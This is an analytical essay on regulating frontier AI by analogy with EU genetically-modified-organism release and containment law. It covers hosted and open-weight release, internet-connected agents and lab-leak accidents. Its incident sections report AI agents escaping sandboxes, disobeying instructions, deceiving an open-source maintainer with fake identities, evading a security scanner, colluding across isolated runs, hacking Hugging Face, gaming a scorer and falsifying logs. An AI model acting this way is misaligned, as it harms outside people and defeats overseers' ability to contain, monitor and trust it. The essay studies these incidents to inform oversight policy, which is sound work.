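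OpenAI made this decision itself, as it had when it delayed the original Astra in August. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of that earlier delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The release directive requires new information about a risk to be reported to the authority immediately, whether it emerges during a trial or while an application to market the organism is pending.

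### Hosted access

Hosted access exposes the public to a model without handing over its weights. "Released" can therefore mean either that other people have the model or that they are exposed to it. Biologists rarely need to separate these meanings because sowing maize in a field, for example, both gives up control of the plants and exposes the surroundings to them.

| | The public has no contact with the model | The public has contact with the model |
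|---|---|---|
| Only the developer controls the weights | Internal use | Hosted access |
| Others also have the weights | Loan of the weights to an evaluator with its own barriers | Open-weight release |

Hosted access counts as release because the legal definition depends on contact. But the contained-use directive largely stops applying once a micro-organism has consent for the market. Applied unchanged to a hosted model, this rule would remove the duty to guard the weights just when many more people had learned how valuable they were. The law should instead require release consent for hosted access and keep the containment rules for the weights. A regulator could do this by attaching conditions to the consent, which Part C already allows.

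Other parts of the release directive suit hosted access better than maize. Monitoring is easier because the developer can record every request. Time-limited consent is easier to enforce because the developer can turn the model off when it expires, although ten years would be far too long for a model that might be obsolete in one. The developer can also intervene while the model is working. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that if Astra's monitor flags an action, a user in ChatGPT or Codex may have to review it, while a task running through the programming interface stops. User review helps when the model has misunderstood the request, but it doesn't prevent misuse by a user who intends an attack.

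A country can use something like the safeguard clause. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered a temporary limit on ChatGPT because of privacy concerns. OpenAI blocked users in Italy, then made changes and restored the service about four weeks later.

Switching off a hosted model doesn't undo what it has already done, such as writing an attack program or deleting a customer's files. Customers may also depend on the model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, users complained so strongly that the company brought the model back for paying customers within days. A hospital or power company that had built its software around a model would have a much stronger reason to object. A regulator should therefore ask developers to show, before release, how they would withdraw a model quickly without causing new harm.

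### Open-weight release cannot be recalled

In January 2025, the Italian authority also acted against the chatbot of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model. Anyone in Italy could still download them and run the model outside DeepSeek's service, and the authority had no practical way to withdraw the model.

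The Brussels think tank CFG argues in *Beyond the binary* that open-weight models have "no undo button". Removing their safeguards is cheap. Some users also weaken the safeguards by accident when they train a model further for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often miss the change.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the same reason for delaying an open-weight model in July 2025, writing that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*). OpenAI published the model the following month. It had first trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and found that even this copy stayed below its High threshold.

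Such a test is much more informative than a test of the model's refusals, because it shows what strangers might do with the weights. But it can only cover the training methods known at the time. A regulator can reverse approval of hosted access if somebody finds a better method, but published weights can't be recalled, so a decision to allow publication also has to be right about methods not yet invented.

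Most of the Part C duties would also have little effect. Downloaded copies would keep working after the consent expired, and the developer could not monitor their use. The directive requires countries to keep registers of where approved crops are grown, but no one could keep a complete register of downloaded files.

### The case for publishing weights

The strongest argument for open-weight release is that the developer cannot recall the model. A developer that can withdraw a hosted model from a criminal can also withdraw it from a university, a competitor or a country. A hospital with its own copy can keep using it even if the developer closes, raises its prices or comes under pressure from a foreign government. The hospital can also keep patients' records on its own computers. CFG reports that the French company Mistral presents its open models as a way for France to gain independence in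 AI.

Published weights also let outsiders study a model without permission. Researchers can examine its internal workings and repeat each other's experiments on the same version, which is difficult if a developer can change or retire it. They may find dangers that the company missed or preferred not to discuss. Open models also bring in people who could not afford to train their own. CFG cites the coding platform GitHub's count of almost 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, nearly twice as many as the year before, but concedes that direct evidence of the economic benefits is still limited.

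Keeping the most capable models closed also has a drawback, because it concentrates power. The blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic could in theory have used the flaws that Mythos Preview found for its own ends. Anthropic instead shared access with defenders, but the public had to rely on its good judgement.

Supporters of open weights can also question whether publishing a model, though irreversible, is much like the irreversible spread of an organism. Maize pollen can spread without anyone's help, but a downloaded model does nothing until somebody pays for the computers to run it, and most people stop using old models when better ones appear. If a comparable model is already available for download, publishing another adds little danger.

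These are good arguments for publishing most models, but they are weaker for a model that could help a few people do very great harm. One terrorist group that kept a copy could still use it after most users had moved on. Biological weapons are the clearest example, because people cannot be protected against a new virus the way software can be repaired. The danger from an old hacking model may shrink over time because software companies can repair the flaws it exploits, provided defenders have better models and install the repairs.

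### The case for tiers

CFG proposes a middle course in which the degree of openness depends on how well a developer has demonstrated safety. Public AI safety institutes would test models against specific threats and set the thresholds. A developer could publish a model's weights if the model passed, but would have to restrict access if there was a credible danger of misuse. This is close to the directive's step-by-step principle. Since publishing the weights is the one step a developer cannot reverse, it should come last and require the most evidence.

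Tiers would still allow open-weight release, often after a delay. A developer could offer a model that can hack software to defenders first, then to the public with safeguards, and publish the weights once companies had fixed the flaws it could find. Each stage would produce evidence to inform the decision about the next. The drawback is that, until the weights were published, the authority or the developer would decide who counts as a trusted partner. Large software companies would probably qualify sooner than a small research group in Nairobi, which might benefit most from having the weights.

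A tiered system also needs other developers to follow it. CFG notes that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. In 2025, Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on general ability tests. Those tests do not measure weapons risk, so the models were not necessarily equally dangerous. But a supporter of open weights could ask what Anthropic's caution achieved if people could download something similar. CFG sees the same mismatch as a reason for common standards.

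European law could make those standards binding on companies in Europe and bar foreign companies from selling hosted access there until they had consent. Neither measure would keep a model out of Europe once someone had published its weights elsewhere, so controlling that last step would require agreement among the few countries whose companies can train such models.

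## Internal agents with internet access

An internal agent often needs contact with the outside world to do its work. To repair a program, it may have to read a manual on the web, download a software package or log in to an account. Bacteria that make insulin, by contrast, can do all their work inside a tank. The company sterilises their sugar and filters their air on the way in, and no live bacteria have to come out. A developer that gives an agent internet access deliberately allows the contact that containment is supposed to limit. That contact makes some of the agent's useful work possible but can also lead to harm, so the developer has to decide how much of each to accept.

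### Five degrees of contact

People use "internet access" for very different arrangements. The table lists five, from the least contact to the most.

| Degree of contact | What the agent can reach | What the work gains | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Files already on its machine | Enough for a proof, or for code that comes with its own tests | The agent fails for lack of a manual or package |
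| Stored copy of the web | Pages and packages that staff saved earlier | Most reference material | Pages go out of date, and some may hide instructions meant to mislead an agent |
| Filtered reading | Approved live sites, through a gateway that only fetches pages | Current manuals and security notices | Requests carry secrets out, or the agent finds a way around the filter |
| Live browsing | Any public page, with its buttons and forms | Sites that work only if the visitor clicks or types | The agent submits something or exploits a flaw in the site |
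| Power to write, send or change things | Email, accounts, public code, suppliers' systems | Whole tasks without a person's help | Deception or damage that nobody can fully undo |

OpenAI has moved its riskiest work to stored copies of the web. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the company's most advanced models now use one during training, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for evaluation as well. A stored copy can also be good enough for ordinary office work. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a setting for organisations with strict data rules, in which ChatGPT searches saved pages instead of the live web. The copy won't include a security notice published this morning, but staff can check new material and add it.

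An agent limited to filtered reading can still send information out, because it has to send a request to fetch a page, and that request can contain something like a line of secret code typed into a search box. Agents may also work around the filter. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude got around limits in its tool for fetching pages and reached data that a website had put behind a fee or an access token.

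On the live web, a click can change something as well as open a page. Anthropic found that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some cases involved US government agency websites. The company judged the real-world impact minimal but has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

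An agent can sometimes reach people outside the company through the company's own systems. If the company shares a chat channel with a supplier, an agent that can post there can write to the supplier's staff, even though its permissions list only internal tools. To find out how much outside contact an agent has, a developer has to check who or what it can reach through each tool.

### OpenAI's long-running model

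In the first half of 2026, OpenAI began limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the same persistence also caused problems.

In one test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The contest's instructions are to publish entries on the coding platform GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent about an hour finding a gap in its sandbox, and published its entry. Earlier models had met the same barrier and given up.

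The entry was harmless and even useful. OpenAI closed it quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it. One came from an Anthropic model that another company was testing. OpenAI could stop its model within minutes of noticing a problem, but it could not take back what the model had published.

On another task, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was doing and openly described the disguise as a way past the scanner. Each step might have looked acceptable to a reviewer who saw only that step.

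OpenAI had not seen such behaviour in its tests before internal use, and it paused access. It built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. The user then reviews what happened and can resume the work if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and everything they missed was of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other machines running under its user's name and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to colleagues.

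OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the next several weeks. The replays are weak evidence about failures that nobody has seen yet, because OpenAI chose situations in which the model had already misbehaved. The person who decides whether to resume a paused session is also the one who wants the work finished, which is a little worrying.

Still, OpenAI probably could not have found all of these problems without letting staff use the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* makes the same point about Mythos Preview, whose most worrying behaviour appeared only during monitored internal use. It concludes that control should depend less on tests beforehand and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

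### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models. In July 2026 it gave seven models a hacking exercise, in which agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute deliberately gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. The institute had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

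Over 122 runs, the agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of its 35 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

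The open internet also connected agents that the institute was testing separately. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol used a login credential that another developer's agent had left in public. A developer that runs a thousand copies of a model in separate sandboxes with live internet access should therefore not assume that the copies are isolated from one another.

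None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox, unlike the models in some other incidents of 2026. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour. The team relied on general network monitoring because it had no monitor for watching the exercise in real time.

These tests support the premise that AI models cause harm through contact with the outside world. The agents could not have taken any of the 19 actions with only a stored copy of the web. But they had much more contact than the tests required. The institute could have downloaded a large collection of hacking tools in advance, though this would have made the tests less realistic, because real attackers choose their own tools and often look for new ones during an attack.

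### What the agents had been told

The instructions for the exercise named the networks the agents should attack and several systems that were out of bounds. But they did not explain how the agents could use the open internet, as OpenAI (2026) points out. The institute had not told the agents to use it only for downloads, or to avoid deceiving people. It had not thought such instructions necessary for models with safety training. In Axios's *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, a source says that the organisations involved had not fully agreed on procedures, so each had its own idea of how tests with internet access would run.

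In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the agent believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. That probably encouraged the misbehaviour, but agents in other runs misbehaved even though they had everything they needed.

An obvious remedy is to tell the agent clearly what it may not do. OpenAI's long-running model had received such an instruction and still published its entry, although the contest's rules conflicted with the instruction. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the remedy more systematically. They took the record of the most serious run up to just before the attack, edited the summary that Mythos 5 used to remember its earlier work, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection.

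At first they added only facts, such as evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and outside the task. Yet it attacked in every run they observed, even after 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

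A plain prohibition therefore worked much better than evidence about who would suffer. It might work even better in the user's own instructions, where people normally put such rules, than in a summary of earlier work. But a prohibition that fails in about one in eight runs is not good enough for a model that can write to strangers. The experiment also suggests that a regulator learns little by asking a model what it would do, because Mythos 5's answers were much better than its behaviour.

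Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by concluding that the maintainer was part of the simulation. For example, it found instructions for AI coding assistants in the project and inferred that an AI ran the project, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such reasoning can mislead a monitor, because the action looks acceptable to anyone who believes the excuse. Stored copies of the web might make the problem worse, because a model that has trained in an artificial world, where its actions never affect anyone, could be quicker to assume that the real web is artificial too. Developers should test for this before they give such a model live access.

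Other models had similar faults. Six of the seven models the researchers compared in this experiment often went ahead with the attack in situations where, when questioned, they said it would harm real people. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, but the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected a test. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* adds that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI had reported that Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems in one of its own hacking tests. Both findings can be true, since a model that behaves well in one kind of test may not do so in another.

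### Contained use or field trial?

If a developer's staff use an unreleased coding agent that can browse the live web and open accounts, there is a decent case that this is still contained use. Containment measures need only limit the agent's contact with the outside world, and several remain in place. The weights stay on the company's computers, a monitor watches the agent, and staff can stop it at any time. No copy of the model stays on the websites it visits, whereas a microbe that reached a field might establish itself there. The developer also isn't offering the model to anyone outside the company. And if downloading a single package counted as release, nearly every coding agent would need a release permit, and the rules would treat a harmless download like a product launch.

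The case for treating this use as release begins with the developer's intention. A developer that lets an agent open accounts on public websites intends it to deal with other people's systems, just as a seed company intends its maize to grow among insects. The people it deals with belong to the general population. In one respect they have less protection than the users of a public chatbot, who have at least chosen to deal with a model, as the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had not. Containment must also give a high level of safety, and in the UK tests safety depended on whether a stranger read some code carefully. The institute concedes that the margin was narrow in several cases.

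I think the case for treating internal use as release is stronger for this agent, because the developer can't rely on the remaining containment measures. But this use looks more like a crop field trial than a product launch, because the developer expects the agent to have contact with the outside world and can still limit that contact. Instead of using a buffer strip, the developer can restrict the agent to certain websites, remove its ability to post, run only a few copies and end the trial after a month.

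Buffers work less well for agents than for maize. Most maize pollen lands within a few dozen metres of the plant, so a wider strip reliably catches more of it. On the internet, an agent can reach a hospital in another country as easily as the next website on its list, and it may look for a way to do so if it cannot finish its task. Distance gives no protection, so the buffer has to restrict what the agent can do. The owners of the websites an agent visits also usually don't know that a trial is taking place, whereas a seed company runs its trial on land whose owner has agreed to it.

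Monitoring is also harder once the developer gives an agent internet access. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described an automatic detector that blocks an action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person if a model unexpectedly gains internet access. Any outside connection from a closed sandbox is a reason for alarm, but connections are normal for an agent with live access, so the monitor has to judge whether each one is harmful. That is much harder, particularly if the agent has a plausible excuse for the connection.

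Field trial rules would have addressed some of what went wrong in the UK tests. Before starting, the institute would have had to describe who and what the agents might affect, how it would monitor them and what it would do in an emergency. It might then have noticed that it had no monitor for the exercise. After the incident, it paused its riskiest hacking tests and adopted fairly similar measures. Its staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has also added live monitoring and that it could resume most of its evaluations by 1 October.

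### Where to draw the line

A regulator could decide that contained use ends when an agent first connects to the live internet. This rule would be easy to check, but it would treat an agent that reads an official software manual like one that sends emails. The regulator could instead decide that contained use ends when an agent gets write access, which would keep all browsing within contained use. Supporters could point out that Anthropic found little real-world impact from its agents' behaviour on live websites, and that the public already uses released agents to browse.

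However, a released model has passed the checks for release, while an unreleased one may have abilities that nobody has measured. It is also hard to let an agent browse live pages without letting it write to them, since almost any page may contain a form. The developer should therefore draw the line between filtered reading and live browsing, based on what the agent could do if it tried, whatever its instructions. Filtered reading would be contained use if a gateway that the agent cannot alter fetches pages only from approved sites, blocks anything that would change those sites, and checks outgoing requests for secrets. Giving an unreleased model live browsing, or any ability to write, send or change things outside the developer's systems, would be a field trial.

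Filtered reading remains doubtful because the gateway may have flaws, and a very capable hacking agent is good at finding them. For class 4 work, it would be safer to allow only a stored copy of web content, or no internet access at all.

A developer can keep some tasks in contained use by having a person review the agent's output before it leaves the company. For example, the agent drafts an email to a supplier, and an employee reads it and decides whether to send it. The supplier receives the agent's output but has no contact with the agent, although the output itself can still cause harm. This works for a few important messages a day, but an employee who has to approve 300 will probably stop reading them, and the agent will then in effect be writing to the supplier directly.

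If live browsing is treated as a field trial, one application could cover many tasks. The release directive lets an authority accept one notification for several trials of the same organism, even on different sites, if they have the same purpose and take place within a defined period. A developer could likewise request three months of live access for up to 50 copies of a coding agent, with a list of the accounts they may use and a monitor that can block actions before they take effect. The authority could also require the developer to tell the people its agents have affected and help them clean up, a condition that maize trials rarely need. After its tests, the UK institute worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left behind and notify the users they had approached.

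## Accidents when containment fails

The case for contained use assumes that developers can build barriers that hold. The contained-use directive is more cautious and sets out what operators and governments must prepare, and whom they must warn, in case the barriers fail. Laboratories have leaked dangerous microbes several times since 2000. In 2026, OpenAI's agents got onto the internet from environments meant to keep them offline and broke into another company's systems.

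### What the directive calls an accident

The European Parliament and Council define an accident as an incident involving "a significant and unintended release" of modified micro-organisms, during contained use, that could endanger health or the environment immediately or later. A few drops of the insulin strain in a drain would probably not count, because the strain is harmless and soon dies. But if a filter fails in a laboratory that studies modified tuberculosis bacteria and live bacteria reach the street, that is an accident even if nobody gets sick.

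If a failure of the barriers could seriously endanger the environment or people outside the premises, the authority must make sure before the work starts that there is an emergency plan, and that bodies an accident could affect, such as a hospital next door, receive information about it without having to ask. This information must also be available to the public.

After an accident, the operator must immediately tell the authority which organisms escaped and in what quantity, what happened, what the effects might be and what the operator has done so far. The government must immediately warn any other EU country that the accident could affect. Where possible, it must also collect enough information for a full analysis. The European Commission keeps these analyses in a register for all EU countries, so inspectors in one country can learn from accidents in another.

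### How often microbes get out

Nobody knows how often microbes escape from laboratories, because no country has a complete record. Stuart Blacksell and colleagues published a broad count in *The Lancet Microbe* in 2024, based on journal articles and media reports from 2000 to 2021. They found 309 people infected in laboratories, eight of whom died. About half of the infections were with one type of salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. They also found 16 escapes from laboratories, including three each of anthrax bacteria, the SARS virus and poliovirus.

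The review's 16 escapes in 22 years, a small number for the whole world, include only incidents that somebody noticed and made public. Nobody knows how many experiments took place either, so the figures can't be used to calculate a failure rate. They are also a poor guide to the size of each escape. In 2019, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and let live *Brucella* bacteria out with its exhaust gas. More than 10,000 people in the area became infected.

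Most of these microbes were natural, so the contained-use directive would not have applied to them even in Europe. The accidents are still useful evidence, because laboratories keep natural and modified pathogens behind the same kinds of barriers.

SARS, a respiratory disease, killed nearly 800 people before the epidemic ended in July 2003. Within a year, the virus had infected laboratory workers in three places. In Singapore, a student working on a different virus caught SARS from a contaminated sample. In Taiwan, a researcher in a laboratory at the highest containment level became infected while cleaning up leaked waste, then flew to a conference before anyone knew he was ill. Neither infected anyone else.

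The escape in Beijing in 2004 was worse. Researchers at a national institute moved virus they believed they had killed from a high-containment laboratory to an ordinary one. Two researchers fell ill. One infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected several other people. In total, nine people fell ill. About four weeks passed between the first symptoms and the official report. Health workers then stopped the outbreak by isolating the patients and monitoring or quarantining about 1,000 of their contacts.

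In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease appeared on a farm in Surrey, England, a few kilometres from Pirbright, where a public research institute and a vaccine company shared a site. The virus was a 1967 strain that survived only in laboratories. Investigators concluded that it had most probably leaked from damaged drains during heavy rain, and that construction lorries had carried contaminated mud to a road near the farm.

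These drains carried waste from its first treatment to its second, so the waste could still contain live virus. The institute and the company had known the drains needed work but had not agreed on who should pay. The government department that licensed the site was also one of the institute's main customers. The virus reached eight farms, and the outbreak cost the government about £47 million and the livestock industry about £100 million.

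At Pirbright and in Beijing, the barriers failed because people neglected them or relied on a step that had not worked. The viruses escaped passively, carried by water, mud and infected researchers.

### The Hugging Face incident, decision by decision

In July 2026, OpenAI tested two models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking to see the most the models could do, so containment depended more on the sandboxes. The table, based on OpenAI's technical report on the incident, shows what happened and what staff decided.

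| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave messages for one another on an internal service for software packages, and some reach the internet | A team notices some of this, but OpenAI does not stop it |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking test take control of the service, and a security tool raises an alarm | Responders trace the activity to the test, and on-call staff advise that stopping it is not required |
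| 4–6 July | The service crashes under the agents' activity | Responders discover the takeover, shut the service down and bring back a repaired version |
| 7 July | The repairs are in place | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8–9 July | Agents get past the network barrier and reach the internet | Nobody stops them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not detect the break-in |
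| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigates |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and blocks the test |
| 21 July | The link between the two investigations is clear | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |
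| 25 July | The investigation continues | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

The decision of 27 June probably mattered most. Responders already knew that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but an alarm about hacking is easy to dismiss during a hacking test. If OpenAI had stopped the test, it would have lost some results and perhaps a few days.

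OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July after repairing the flaws it had found. The incident response leaders had not understood how important the agents' messages were. The research model had also been training while the message board and the unintended internet access existed, so it may have learned to look for both. By 8 July, agents had found another way to use the service.

During the break-in, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. Fortune reported that the agents had also hacked four other services. OpenAI reported that they attacked one service besides Hugging Face and used exposed passwords and keys to get into accounts elsewhere. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

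The alarm on 19 July came from the agents' separate actions against OpenAI's own systems, not from the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, OpenAI might have learned of its part in the break-in only from Hugging Face's investigators.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The estimate may well be right, but staff let the test continue after the alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. Better monitoring would not have changed that decision, so OpenAI's new incident procedures are at least as important. They are meant to specify which behaviour staff must escalate, and who can stop the work, notify the people affected and approve a restart.

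### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 found the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

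Many of the agents that started the attack had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for a way to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI's report gives more weight to the aim of finding solutions there. Agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their tasks.

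Some agents also falsified the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. Investigators of an AI accident therefore have to consider whether the agents changed the records, a problem that doesn't arise after a leak of bacteria, though those records may be poor. An AI developer needs to keep its logs where the agents cannot access them.

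Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where the report notes it. METR had to rely heavily on AI agents, which it says are often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

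The investigation left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response and planned repairs. It therefore explains why the agents attacked much better than it explains why staff let the test continue in June. METR also acknowledges that trying not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions.

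An authority with the directive's powers would not need an invitation, and could ask about staff decisions as well as agent behaviour. But it might struggle to work as quickly as METR did. METR's team was inside OpenAI nine days after the company discovered the link to Hugging Face, and published its findings four weeks later.

### The escape of September 2026

On 20 September, an agent working on a search task in an OpenAI training run was supposed to see only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot, as Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. The network barrier has to stop an agent from reaching the real web, because a stored copy only gives it something to read.

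OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). But the automatic shutdown system failed, and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. Under the rules OpenAI had adopted in August, staff were supposed to be able to stop such activity within about an hour.

Before the run, OpenAI had prepared a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the work is safe. It was based on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but detection helps only if someone or something then stops the model.

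OpenAI responded more cautiously than it had after the takeover it discovered on 5 July, when it restarted its hacking tests within two days. This time it stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and searched for further gaps. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that this work resumed on 1 October.

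OpenAI then used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. It reported in October that the models had escaped from hardened virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to keep a program away from the real one. The models had also found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that they had found several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems.

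These results are alarming because OpenAI's barriers still had serious gaps after the summer's repairs, but reassuring because the company and its invited testers found those gaps during deliberate attacks. The tests cannot show how many gaps remain.

By November, OpenAI also had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to its account of managing frontier risk. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. A 35-second stop would have made a large difference in September if someone had given the order. In June, on-call staff saw the alarm and advised that stopping was unnecessary.

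### What escaped was the ability to act

No published account of either incident reports that the weights left OpenAI's computers. The models acted on systems elsewhere from those computers. If a law just replaced "micro-organism" with "model" in the directive's definition, an event might count as an accident only if a copy of the model got out, so a break-in at a company by seven hundred agents might not count.

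This could be treated as a cybersecurity incident, for which other laws already exist, but those laws might not require the AI developer to report it. European data protection law, for example, generally gives a company 72 hours to report a breach, but only if the breach involved personal data, and the duty falls mainly on the company that held the data. The victim may also not know that an AI model was responsible. When Hugging Face announced its incident, even OpenAI didn't know that its own agents had caused it.

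An AI law could instead define an accident as a significant, unintended event during contained use that could cause harm and in which the weights leave the developer's control or a running model acts on outside people or systems. This would cover both incidents at OpenAI, although the company might argue that a brief visit to a chatbot was not significant. It would not cover the UK institute's July tests, because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access. The rules for field trials would have to cover those tests.

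The operator's first report would also need different contents. The directive requires the identity and quantity of the organisms. After an AI accident, the operator would need to report which model was involved, how many copies were running, which safeguards were off, which outside accounts and systems the agents had reached, and whether the weights were secure.

If the weights are secure, an AI developer has an advantage over a laboratory in stopping an accident. Closing the institute could not stop the SARS outbreak once a nurse in Beijing had been infected, but OpenAI could prevent its agents from doing anything new by stopping every copy.

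The developer still has to clean up, and it has more kinds of things to look for than after an escape of bacteria: stolen passwords, copied files, new accounts and programs that may still be running. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model, which had taken no part in the earlier attack, found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the internal service.

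The clean-up also has to reach people who may not know they were affected. KSL reported that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. A developer has to search its records for every outside system that an agent might have touched, whereas a laboratory can test the soil around its drains.

### Agents look for gaps

The virus escaped from Pirbright through a combination of a cracked pipe, heavy rain and passing lorries. Had the pipe been sound, the virus would have stayed in it indefinitely. An AI agent, however, may test every part of its containment for weaknesses, even if its only goal is to find a missing file or get a better score. OpenAI's long-running model had already behaved this way in its sandbox.

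Running many copies of a model makes an escape much more likely. Suppose each copy has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out during a test. If a developer runs 10,000 copies that search independently, the chance that at least one gets out is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the copies can also exchange messages, one that finds a way out can quickly share it with all the others.

Microbes also have many chances to escape. A tank may hold trillions of bacteria, and a chance mutation can remove a weakness meant to keep them inside, such as the need for a rare nutrient. Biologists have long taken this into account. US guidelines required that fewer than one cell in 100 million of some weakened strains survive under conditions outside the laboratory. But mutations occur whether or not they help the bacteria escape, and biologists can measure how often they happen in a test culture and rely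 on the result as long as the strain and conditions stay the same.

AI developers can also measure how often agents escape, but the result soon goes out of date. The next model may be better at finding gaps, and the same model may do better with more time or a new tool. A repair also provides less security than it does in a laboratory, where a virus won't search for another way out after engineers seal a cracked drain. OpenAI's agents found a new way to use the repaired service within about two days.

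The usual answer is to add more barriers, but an agent that gets past one can start studying the next, and if both depend on the same software, it may need to find only one flaw. Two barriers that each fail once in 1,000 attempts will therefore fail together more often than the once in a million expected if their failures were independent. OpenAI now recommends overlapping controls that work independently of one another. This is good advice even if the odds are worse than one in a million, because every extra barrier slows the agent and gives the monitors another chance to notice.

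OpenAI's attacks on its own barriers are another sensible response. A developer should repeat such tests for every new model and after every significant change to the network. The tests are limited because they use existing models, while the barriers must contain the next one. The developer could allow for this by giving the attacking models more help than a contained model would get, such as the design of the sandbox and several weeks to attack it.

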